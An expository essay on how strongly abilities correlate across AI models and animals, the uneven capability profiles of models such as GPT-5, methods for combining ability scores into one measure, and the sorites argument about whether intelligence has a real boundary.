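The mark test for self-recognition gives each animal a pass or a fail, and in most species tested, every animal failed. When every animal in a group has the same score, the correlation between that score and anything else is undefined, so a larger study alone would not show whether self-recognition correlates with memory, planning or tool use. Researchers would also need a measure on which animals of the same species differ, such as how quickly they stop treating a reflection as a rival.

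## How strongly abilities correlate in AI models

Test scores correlate much more strongly across language models than across animals or people. A model that does well on science questions nearly always does well at programming and mathematics too. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that abilities are only loosely related, because scores can correlate across models for reasons that have little to do with how the abilities themselves are related. Models whose scores correlate can also share large gaps in what they can do.

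### One factor for most of the variation

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Eight benchmarks had enough scores in common to compare. All 28 correlations between pairs of these eight were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96 and averaging 0.82.

Nineteen of the models had scores on all five of the main tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, writing short programs, and graduate-level science. A single dimension accounted for 90 percent of the variation in their scores. By the formula used for animals, it would account for 35 percent if the five tests correlated like typical animal tests, and 49 percent if they correlated like the parts of a human IQ test.

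Haznitrama and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger sample of 156 models and 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, whereas the highest loading among the tamarins' tasks was 0.54.

The two percentages are closer than they look. Haznitrama and colleagues counted only the variation that tests share, so their 75 percent implies an average correlation of about 0.75. Five tests with that correlation would give 80 percent by Krakauer's method.

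In an earlier study from 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac attributed about 66 percent of the variation in 591 models' scores on 12 benchmarks to one factor. According to Krakauer, they preferred to call this factor achievement instead of intelligence because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to handle new problems.

### The "fall" of the general factor

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a weaker correlation between scores. Between March 2023 and March 2024, when most developers were building larger versions of the same kind of model, one dimension accounted for 92 percent of the variation on the five tests. Among models released from April to September 2024, it accounted for 77 percent, while the average score rose from 59 to 80 percent. Krakauer thinks developers had begun to specialise, for example by tuning some models for programming.

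The figure on four of the tests fell again, to 64 percent, after models that reason at length before answering appeared in September 2024. But only four models from that period have complete scores, and Krakauer accepts that this is too few to confirm a second factor.

The evidence for the earlier fall is also weak, because each of those two periods has only seven models. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.71, roughly the average that 77 percent implies, could plausibly reflect a true correlation anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.95. The first period also lasted about twice as long as the second, so its later models had more time to overtake its earlier ones on everything. As scores rose, models bunched together near the top of the easier tests, which can lower a correlation even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

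Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between skills. With the main dimension removed from the five tests, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. This average is not evidence that getting better at one skill makes a model worse at another, because the calculation would produce a similar average for almost any set of models. The five tests contributed almost equally to the main dimension, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. Five measures that always add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of about −0.25.

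### Why the correlations are so high

Samples of models usually mix old and new ones, and new models are better at nearly everything. This alone can make unrelated skills correlate, as these invented scores show.

| | Old A | Old B | Old C | Old D | New A | New B | New C | New D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Chess puzzles | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 80 |

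The correlation between translation and chess is exactly 0 among the four old models and also among the four new ones. Across all eight, it is 0.96, and a single dimension that only separates old models from new ones accounts for 98 percent of the variation.

Krakauer estimated the effect of release date in real data by subtracting the score expected for each model's release date from its actual score. The main dimension's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, and the average correlation was then 0.71. Release date therefore explains part of the general factor, but the remaining correlation is still about twice the typical correlation between parts of a human IQ test.

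Differences in model size also account for some of the correlation between abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between task scores was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from each model's size (its number of weights). Correlations varied widely between pairs of tasks. Two tasks that involved looking up attributes in a list correlated at 0.93, while a task about sports and a puzzle about who is lying correlated at only 0.11.

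Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size, which predicted nearly half of the variation in it. In the original analysis, one factor covered 72 percent of the shared variation. When Kearns included size and also rescaled the scores to allow for floors and ceilings, there were instead two factors of similar importance, covering 41 and 36 percent. Rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same result, at 41 and 37 percent. The general factor's dominance therefore depended more on how Kearns scaled the scores than on whether the analysis included size.

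The tests given to models also resemble each other more than those in most animal studies. Krakauer's five main tests all use written questions with definite answers, and two are mathematics tests. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks measure much the same thing. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers work to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Model scores are probably also less noisy than animal scores, since a benchmark usually has hundreds or thousands of questions, whereas an animal may get only a few trials.

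Testing models on a wider range of tasks reveals more separate skills. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarising, conversation and ethical judgement, and described the results with eight factors. Two question-answering tests belonged to different factors because one required physics and the other required finding evidence in documents. Two models with almost equal overall user ratings had clearly different skill profiles.

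These eight factors do not rule out a strong general factor. Maimon and colleagues assumed that the underlying skills were uncorrelated and wanted enough factors to cover 85 percent of the variation. An analysis set up this way tends to split whatever the tasks have in common among several factors.

### Correlated scores, uneven abilities

A correlation across models shows whether the models that score higher on one test also score higher on another. Even a perfect correlation would not show that models are equally good at both, because calculating r involves subtracting each test's average, which removes differences in difficulty between tests. If every model scored 50 points lower on counting objects than on algebra, the correlation between the two could still be 1. To find out whether a particular model is good at one thing and bad at another, we need its profile of scores across tests.

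*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives such a profile for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). It uses ten areas of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of research on how people's test scores correlate. Each area is worth ten points, and a well-educated adult who is highly proficient in it would score all ten.

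| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in every area, as a general factor would predict. Yet GPT-5's scores ranged from full marks to zero, with the zero for tasks such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier that day or the plot of a film from last weekend. This is the largest gap in its profile, but a factor analysis would not detect it, because the method relies on differences between models and GPT-4 also scored zero.

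Some of the middling scores also combine a strength with a weakness. For retrieving long-term memories, GPT-5 got four of the six points for fluently producing stored ideas but none of the four for avoiding invented facts. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such gaps with "capability contortions", such as putting a whole set of documents in the model's context to make up for its inability to store new memories, or having it search the web because its recall of facts is unreliable.

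### Profiles from 2026

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* covers six AI systems and 18 abilities. The systems' strengths included social cognition, facts and language, while their weaknesses included instrumental reasoning, or working out how to use things to reach a goal. Performance varied more across abilities than across model families.

Vision seems to have changed the most since GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10, though later studies used different tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions cover 136 problems, each in four versions. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four versions right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers.

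| Strictest score | Mathematics and rules | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98% | 84% | 73% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83% | 83% | 74% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71% | 82% | 33% | 31% |
| Average of all 18 models | 81% | 72% | 58% | 54% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly the same across abilities on these questions, and Claude Fable 5.2 did twice as well on vision as its previous version. Most models were still much less reliable with pictures than with mathematics. Visual perception errors caused 73 percent of the wrong answers across the 18 models, mainly because the models misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects.

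That figure does not measure how often visual errors occur in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong, and 58 percent of the final questions include a picture. An AI model also sorted the errors by cause, although a second model produced almost the same share, 72 percent.

AI models can be much worse at one ability than another even when the two are highly correlated. In the same scores, the correlation between mathematics and vision across the 18 models is 0.87, but the average model scored 27 points lower on vision. The correlation is lower among the nine best models, at 0.73, as we would expect from a group whose members are more alike.

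*HumanSightBench (2026)* divides vision itself into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score outright in 11 of them but was behind Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. Counting was especially hard. On 62 percent of the counting questions, the eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra all failed in all three runs.

Models can also outperform people on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench (2026)*, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people on every category of spatial question about real images, with the largest advantage on questions that depended on a distance in centimetres. People did better than all the base models on simulated scenes. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions, but it is enough to show that models are not weak at every kind of visual task.

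### Basic cognitive tasks

The ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested on the working-memory game also took two other tests from human psychology. In one, Raven's matrices, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with the last one missing and has to work out what it is. People average about 81 percent with pictures, but a small group managed only 43 to 44 percent when the researchers replaced the pictures with strings of symbols. The models, by contrast, did better with text than with pictures.

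In the other test, the player sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. After several correct answers in a row, the rule changes without warning. The models did best on this test, and several reached the human range. When weaker models failed on the picture version, they had usually found the right rule but then stopped following it or went back to one already shown to be wrong.

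The models' average score across all three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. For the picture version of the matrices alone, the correlation with those benchmarks was only 0.09. With so few models, that result could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that the general factor might look weaker if benchmarks included more tests of basic abilities, especially with pictures.

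### Why abilities are uneven

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the models' strengths to training data. The internet contains huge amounts of factual writing, worked mathematics and computer code, and developers can also generate new mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Models get much less direct practice at tracking an object that has rolled behind a sofa. They also cannot store lasting memories, but that is because their weights stop changing at release.

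Longer reasoning improves some abilities much more than others. When Kelly and colleagues made Gemini 4 Carbon reason less, its strictest score on mathematics and rules fell from 98 to 55 percent, while its vision score fell only from 70 to 67 percent. A model can check each step of a calculation by writing it out, but if it has misread a picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong facts. *Humanity's Sixth Sense (2026)* supports this explanation. In 8,573 failed attempts at image questions, 53 percent of the errors were in perception, 41 percent were in inferring things the image implied, and only 5 percent were in abstract reasoning.

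Models also tend to answer the familiar version of a question. In about 8 percent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. This weakness comes from training on so much text.

Developers use broadly similar methods and data, which helps explain why scores are both correlated and uneven. Models with more training tend to improve on everything these methods are good for, so their scores on those abilities rise together. The shared methods also leave different models with the same gaps. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, when at least five models failed a task, typically 80 percent of those models failed for the same reason.

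### Whether human abilities are the right categories

A profile built from human abilities may misdescribe a machine. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups abilities by how people differ from one another, and models may differ in other ways. Krakauer's data provide weak evidence of this. With the main dimension removed, competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, while school arithmetic correlated with programming at 0.53. If that pattern is real, "mathematics" is not a single ability in models. But the pattern comes from 19 models, and the correlation between competition mathematics and science nearly disappeared in the later of the two periods.

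Different tasks are also hard for people and for models. Across 19 types of question that Kelly and colleagues wrote, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, which was hard for models. The researchers had chosen questions that made models fail, which may have exaggerated the contrast. On the basic cognitive tasks, though, only two of ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had difficulty with the same conditions as people.

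Tests designed for humans may also measure something different when a machine takes them. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* gives the example of testing whether a model understands other people's thoughts. The model might pass by matching the questions to similar ones in its training data, then fail in an unfamiliar situation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that researchers have to decide how to adapt each test, including what conditions to set for memory. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories, for instance, depends on not counting external notes as part of the system.

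Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so human abilities are the natural place to start. Burnell and colleagues concede that some human abilities may be irrelevant to machines and that machines probably have abilities people lack. They call their list a starting point and judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it.

This answer works well for judging whether a machine can do what people do. If a job requires keeping track of hidden objects, a machine doing it needs that ability as much as a person does, and employers never test for it only because nearly every adult has it. But the answer is a poor guide to how a machine's abilities are organised, since a list of human abilities leaves out any ability that nobody thought to include.

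For practical purposes, a profile should be judged by how well it predicts performance on new tasks. The workplace profiles use a method designed to make such predictions. An AI model rates each question from 0 to 5 on how much of each ability it demands, and the researchers estimate the level at which a system begins to fail. They compare this to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres, which is more useful than knowing that the athlete cleared 85 percent of past jumps.

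The comparison works less well if a system fails unpredictably at tasks of the same difficulty, since an athlete who can jump two metres should not keep knocking down one particular bar at one metre. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the others. When one of the top 12 models made any mistakes in a group of four versions, they were usually all on one version, and it answered the other three correctly on all six tries.

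## Turning a profile of abilities into one score

Intelligence is a multidimensional concept, meaning that how intelligent something is depends on several factors. Hedden and Nebel give democracy as another example in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, since how democratic a country is depends on its elections, voter turnout, civil liberties and courts. To turn a profile of abilities into one number, someone has to decide how much each ability counts.

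### When one profile clearly beats another

If one system is at least as good as another at every ability and better at at least one, it ranks higher whatever weights we choose. GPT-5 beat GPT-4 in this way on the ten-area profile. We don't need a common scale for the abilities, because we only need to know which system is better at each one.

How often this happens depends on how strongly the abilities correlate. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and we pick two members of a group at random. The chance that the one with the better score on one test also has the better score on another is:

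chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

If one of two animals is better at one ability, the chance that it is also better at a second is 56 percent, given the average correlation for animals of 0.185. For two AI models the chance is 81 percent, given the average correlation of 0.82 across Krakauer's AI benchmarks. The more abilities we compare, the less often one system is better at all of them. With four unrelated abilities this happens one time in eight, and with ten it happens one time in 512. We can therefore often rank two AI models without choosing weights, but seldom two jays. Clark's nutcracker and a language model can't be ranked without weights, since each is better at something.

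### Averages and weights

These two invented systems also have no clear winner.

| | Memory | Planning | Self-knowledge | Tool use | Plain average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 52 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

They have the same plain average. B has a higher geometric mean, calculated by multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root, because this method penalises uneven profiles.

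Unequal weights can put either system ahead. If memory and tool use count for 40 percent each and the other two abilities for 10 percent each, A's average is 78. Swapping the weights lowers it to 42. B averages 60 either way, so A scores higher whenever memory and tool use together carry more than half the weight.

We can't work out the right weights from the scores alone, but we sometimes can from the intended use. Suppose each score is a percentage chance of success. If every task needs only one of the abilities, and each ability is needed equally often, both systems complete 60 percent of tasks. If every task needs all four, and success at one does not affect success at another, we multiply the chances, so A completes 7 percent of tasks and B completes 13 percent. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as this product, so it suits work in which failure at any one ability causes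 the whole task to fail. A is the better choice for someone who only needs memory and tool use.

Averaging also treats a point on one test as equal to a point on another. Suppose we switch to an easier planning test, on which A scores 50 and B scores 70. A's average rises to 65 and B's to 62.5, so A now ranks above B although neither system has changed. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that critics have raised this objection to plain averages for AI benchmarks, but that many prominent test suites still use them by default.

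### Letting each measure vote

One way to avoid comparing points is to use only the systems' ranking on each measure, treating each ranking as a vote. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to published results for language models on questions in 57 subjects. These are the results for three older models on formal logic, where less time and shorter output count as better.

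| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. A majority vote across the measures therefore produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

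Averaging each model's rank across the measures avoids circles, but adding another model can reverse the order of two models already ranked. On world history questions, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 among 15 models. When the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell below GPT-3.5. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one coherent ranking and also meet three modest conditions. An option that every voter prefers to another must rank above it, the order of two options must depend only on how voters rank those two, and no single voter may always decide the outcome. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden liken combining the dimensions of a word to combining people's preferences.

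Arrow's result applies to rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, but real measurements may be more orderly. For example, majority voting works if we can line the models up so that, on every measure, rank falls steadily on either side of a single best model. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested. Developers can't assume the pattern holds, but they can check for it before they publish a ranking.

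### Legg and Hutter's formula

The purest attempt at a single scale is Legg and Hutter's definition, which adds up an agent's success in every environment a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Σ means that we add up the results for all the environments.
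- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Complete success in the 3-bit environment counts as much as complete success in 128 of the 10-bit ones. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which takes many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a very basic learner that only records which action has brought the most reward after each observation.

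The weights have to be unequal, since there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that looks for simple patterns first will do well in simple environments, which count more towards its score.

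An environment's complexity does not measure its difficulty. One with elaborate rules is still easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

The choice of reference computer is a more serious problem. Legg and Hutter point out that switching computers lengthens the shortest programs by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable computers. But a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

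Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of weights can matter. They describe an environment in which one first action brings full reward forever and another brings nothing forever. A permitted choice of weights gives this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight. Every agent that starts with the good action then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the bad one scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do. They also prove that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some reference computer brings its score as close as we like to the maximum. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to create, is "entirely subjective". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had similarly shown that, with a suitable reference computer, a single environment can determine an agent's score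 almost completely.

These reference computers are contrived, and ordinary ones might agree much better. One proposal is to use the computer with the fewest internal states. Another is to require that a short program can translate between the chosen computer and a standard one, but Leike and Hutter reply that someone then has to choose the standard. So the formula still requires someone to choose weights, but they do it by choosing a computer instead of by weighing memory against planning.

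We also can't avoid the choice by looking for an agent that does at least as well as another in every environment. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent beats another in this way across all computable environments. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment gives full reward for one action and nothing for the other, and another environment does the reverse. GPT-5 could beat GPT-4 on every ability listed only because the list was limited to ten.

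### Penalising uneven profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten areas equally, to favour breadth, and add up the points. GPT-4 scores 27 percent and GPT-5 scores 57 percent. Under this rule, GPT-5's full marks in mathematics make up for its zero in storing memories.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence should require adequate ability in every area. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages with an adjustable number p:

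average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n areas. When p is 1, this is the plain average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls further, weak areas lower the result more, until only the lowest score matters. The coherence score averages the result over all p from −1 to 1. Fourati starts from a plain average of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the total Hendrycks and colleagues give. The table adds the two invented systems.

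| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| System A | 60 | 56 | 52 | 48 | 45 | 52 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

GPT-5 and system A have similar plain averages, but GPT-5's coherence score is less than half of A's, mostly because GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth of full marks. Using 1 percent instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16 to 39 and its coherence score from 24 to about 36. Going from no memory storage to almost none would hardly change what the model can do, so it shouldn't raise the coherence score by half.

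The result also depends on how finely we divide the abilities. GPT-5 gets 60 percent for hearing, with full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm or music. When Fourati takes a geometric mean within hearing, that score falls to almost zero. Someone who treated speech recognition as a separate area would get a different overall score from the same test results.

Fourati supports the coherence score by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a newer version of Chollet's puzzles. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent there, which is closer to the model's coherence score of 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard the puzzles are. The bottleneck argument is better, but it only applies to tasks that need the weak ability. A model that can't remember what happened the day before will struggle as a long-term assistant but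 can still check a proof. Fourati accepts that no single number captures general intelligence and recommends reporting the plain average alongside the stricter measures.

### Capability and generality

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single score with two. It orders tasks by difficulty, h, and plots ψ(h), the share of tasks an agent solves at each difficulty.

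capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2 ∫ h × ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality = 1 ÷ S

Capability is the area under the curve, so it increases with every success. The integral in the second formula gives more weight to successes on harder tasks. For a given capability, the spread is therefore smallest when an agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none above it. The three agents below all have a capability of 5 on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

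| What the agent solves | Capability | ∫ h × ψ(h) dh | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 12.5 | √(25 − 25) = 0 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | √(50 − 25) = 5 |
| Only tasks above difficulty 5 | 5 | 37.5 | √(75 − 25) ≈ 7.1 |

The agent that solves all the easier tasks has infinite generality because its spread is zero. The other two have generalities of 0.2 and 0.14. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rescale generality to run from −1 to 1 so that they can compare different tests. On this scale, the three agents score 1, 0 and −1.

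The general factor, g, describes how a group varies, but generality can be calculated for a single agent. Generality also doesn't require high capability, so a program that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is completely general. However, the measure can't show which ability is missing. An agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty might be succeeding at random, or it might solve every memory task and no planning task.

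In one experiment, 496 people solved 23 mazes of varying size and layout. Their average generality on the rescaled measure was 0.31, and about 13 percent scored below zero because they did relatively badly on the easier mazes. Some individuals were very general even though no single factor accounted for more than 12.3 percent of the variation in results, so a group can contain general individuals without having a strong general factor.

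Another test had 48 people and 12 programs continue series of letters. The people had an average generality of 0.45. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series with regular steps but failed simpler ones with other patterns.

People were also the most general group at recognising distorted pictures, ahead of macaques and six neural networks. But on a test of learning from rewards, simple learning programs were more general than people and about as capable. All these programs date from 2021 or earlier, so we can't infer from the results how general current models are.

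Ten rats had to tell a new smell from one they had smelled before, with up to 72 smells to remember. Their average generality was only 0.28 with difficulty measured by the number of smells, because they did almost as well with many smells as with few. The low score may be due more to this measure of difficulty than to the rats, since the number of smells may not be what makes the task hard for them.

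In an analysis of 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species, the results depended on how difficulty was measured, even though the programs' answers stayed the same. In one version, a flower was difficult if many of the ten flowers most like it belonged to other species. In the other, it was difficult if a decision tree needed many steps to classify it. The programs' average generality was 0.75 in the first version and 0.84 in the second, and a different program was the most general. The correlation between capability and generality changed from −0.32 to 0.11.

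The same issue would affect the language models that Kelly and colleagues tested, which tended to do best on the types of question that people found hardest. If difficulty is measured by how many people fail a task, those models would look like the agent that solves only the hard tasks. They could look much more general if difficulty is measured by the computation each task requires. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think a universal measure of difficulty may be possible, but until one exists, a generality score needs to be reported with the definition of difficulty it uses.

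### Ten faculties, each compared with people

In Google DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues avoid an overall score. They list eight basic faculties and two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. The four abilities in the invented example belong to four different faculties. Memory is its own faculty, while planning comes under executive functions, self-knowledge under metacognition (knowing about one's own thinking), and tool use under generation (the ability to produce text, speech and actions).

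In the framework, researchers first test a system on many tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. They then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they report what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty, along with the uncertainty in each result. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are hypothetical.

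Scoring each faculty by the percentage of people a system beats puts the faculties on a common scale, but it distorts the size of differences in performance. A system that beats everyone gets the same score whether its lead is tiny or enormous. On a task that nearly all adults do perfectly, a few mistakes could put a system below almost the whole sample.

Burnell and colleagues single out the standard of beating the median person on all ten faculties, which is much harder than being as capable as a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Even if every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in 11 would beat the median on all ten.

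The problem of weights also arises within each faculty. Memory, for example, includes remembering facts, events, skills and things to do later. If a language model has an excellent memory for facts but none for last week's conversation, both results have to go into a single memory score. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to calculate it, but they mention simply combining the task results or using a statistical model to estimate an underlying ability.

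### When a single number is useful

A single score works well when abilities rise and fall together, as they do in Krakauer's five main benchmarks. A model's overall score on those benchmarks predicts its rank on similar tests fairly well, but is a poor guide to how it would do at something they don't test, such as storing new memories.

A single number is also useful when a particular job determines the weights, or for tracking progress under a fixed scoring rule. The rise from 27 to 57 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is informative because Hendrycks and colleagues scored both models the same way. Comparing scores produced by different rules is less informative. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the leading measures of AGI measure different quantities rather than estimating the same one. It considers the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform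 a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on performance, but failed under definitions based on a human ability profile or on efficiency in learning new skills.

The main loss is that system A and system B get the same score, although they would suit different jobs and fail in different ways. A single score can also reward narrow improvements. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many tests a developer must train for to reach the top of a ranking based on averages. A model whose average across ten tests is 2 points behind needs 20 more points in total, and all of them could come from one test. Publishing the separate scores next to the average would expose this and let readers apply weights that suit their own purposes.

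## Does a vague boundary mean there is no boundary?

Anyone who wants to divide beings into intelligent and unintelligent has to choose a cut-off, even if everyone agrees on a single score. If 60 is high enough, it seems unfair to withhold the word from a system that scores 59. Some people infer that the division is unreal. Their argument is:

1. The abilities we take as signs of intelligence vary by degree.
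2. No small step in these abilities turns an unintelligent being into an intelligent one.
3. So there is no real difference between intelligent and unintelligent beings.

These small steps also happen in reality. Each of our ancestors was about as intelligent as its parents, yet the line goes back to single cells. A language model starts with random weights and produces gibberish, and training changes the weights a little at a time. Nobody can point to the generation or the training step at which intelligence began.

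### Heaps, days and nights

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. It starts with a clear case and reaches an absurd conclusion by steps too small to matter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Sorites Paradox*, 1997), one grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't, and so on, until we conclude that a million grains don't make a heap either.

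The reasoning works just as well backwards. A million grains make a heap, and taking one away never destroys it, so a single grain is a heap. In the same way, we conclude that no human is intelligent if we move forward one generation at a time from the first cells, but that the first cells were intelligent if we move back from a living person.

The lack of an exact dividing point between intelligent and unintelligent beings doesn't show, on its own, that there is no real difference between them. Light fades gradually at dusk, and day doesn't end at any particular second, but noon is still different from midnight. Inferring that a distinction is unreal because it has no exact boundary is called the continuum fallacy. Someone faced with two absurd results might commit it by denying the distinction, as in step 3.

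A few philosophers have accepted conclusions like step 3 for vague words in general. In 1979 Peter Unger argued that, strictly speaking, there are no children, although it is useful to talk as if there were. His position is consistent, but it gives no special reason to doubt that intelligence exists, because the same reasoning implies that there are no tall people or old people either.

Premise 2 could also be false for an ordinary scientific reason. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it’s neither determinately true nor determinately false*, gives the example of water, which changes little as it cools until a small further drop in temperature freezes it and changes many of its properties at once. Only experiments can settle whether any mental ability appears that abruptly.

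### What is wrong with the second premise

Most abilities probably don't appear that abruptly, so philosophers have looked for a fault in the reasoning itself. To compare their answers, suppose intelligence depended on a single score from 0 to 100. Everyone agrees that anything scoring above 60 is intelligent and anything scoring below 40 is not, but people hesitate over cases in between, such as a crow that scores 50.

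Epistemicists think the word "intelligent" has a sharp boundary that we cannot know. It might be at 53, in which case the crow is not intelligent, and premise 2 is false for the step from 52 to 53. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, thinks people's use of a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. We also can't know that something just above the boundary is intelligent, because we could easily have been wrong. This theory preserves ordinary logic, but it is hard to believe that our loose use of a word fixes its boundary to within a single point.

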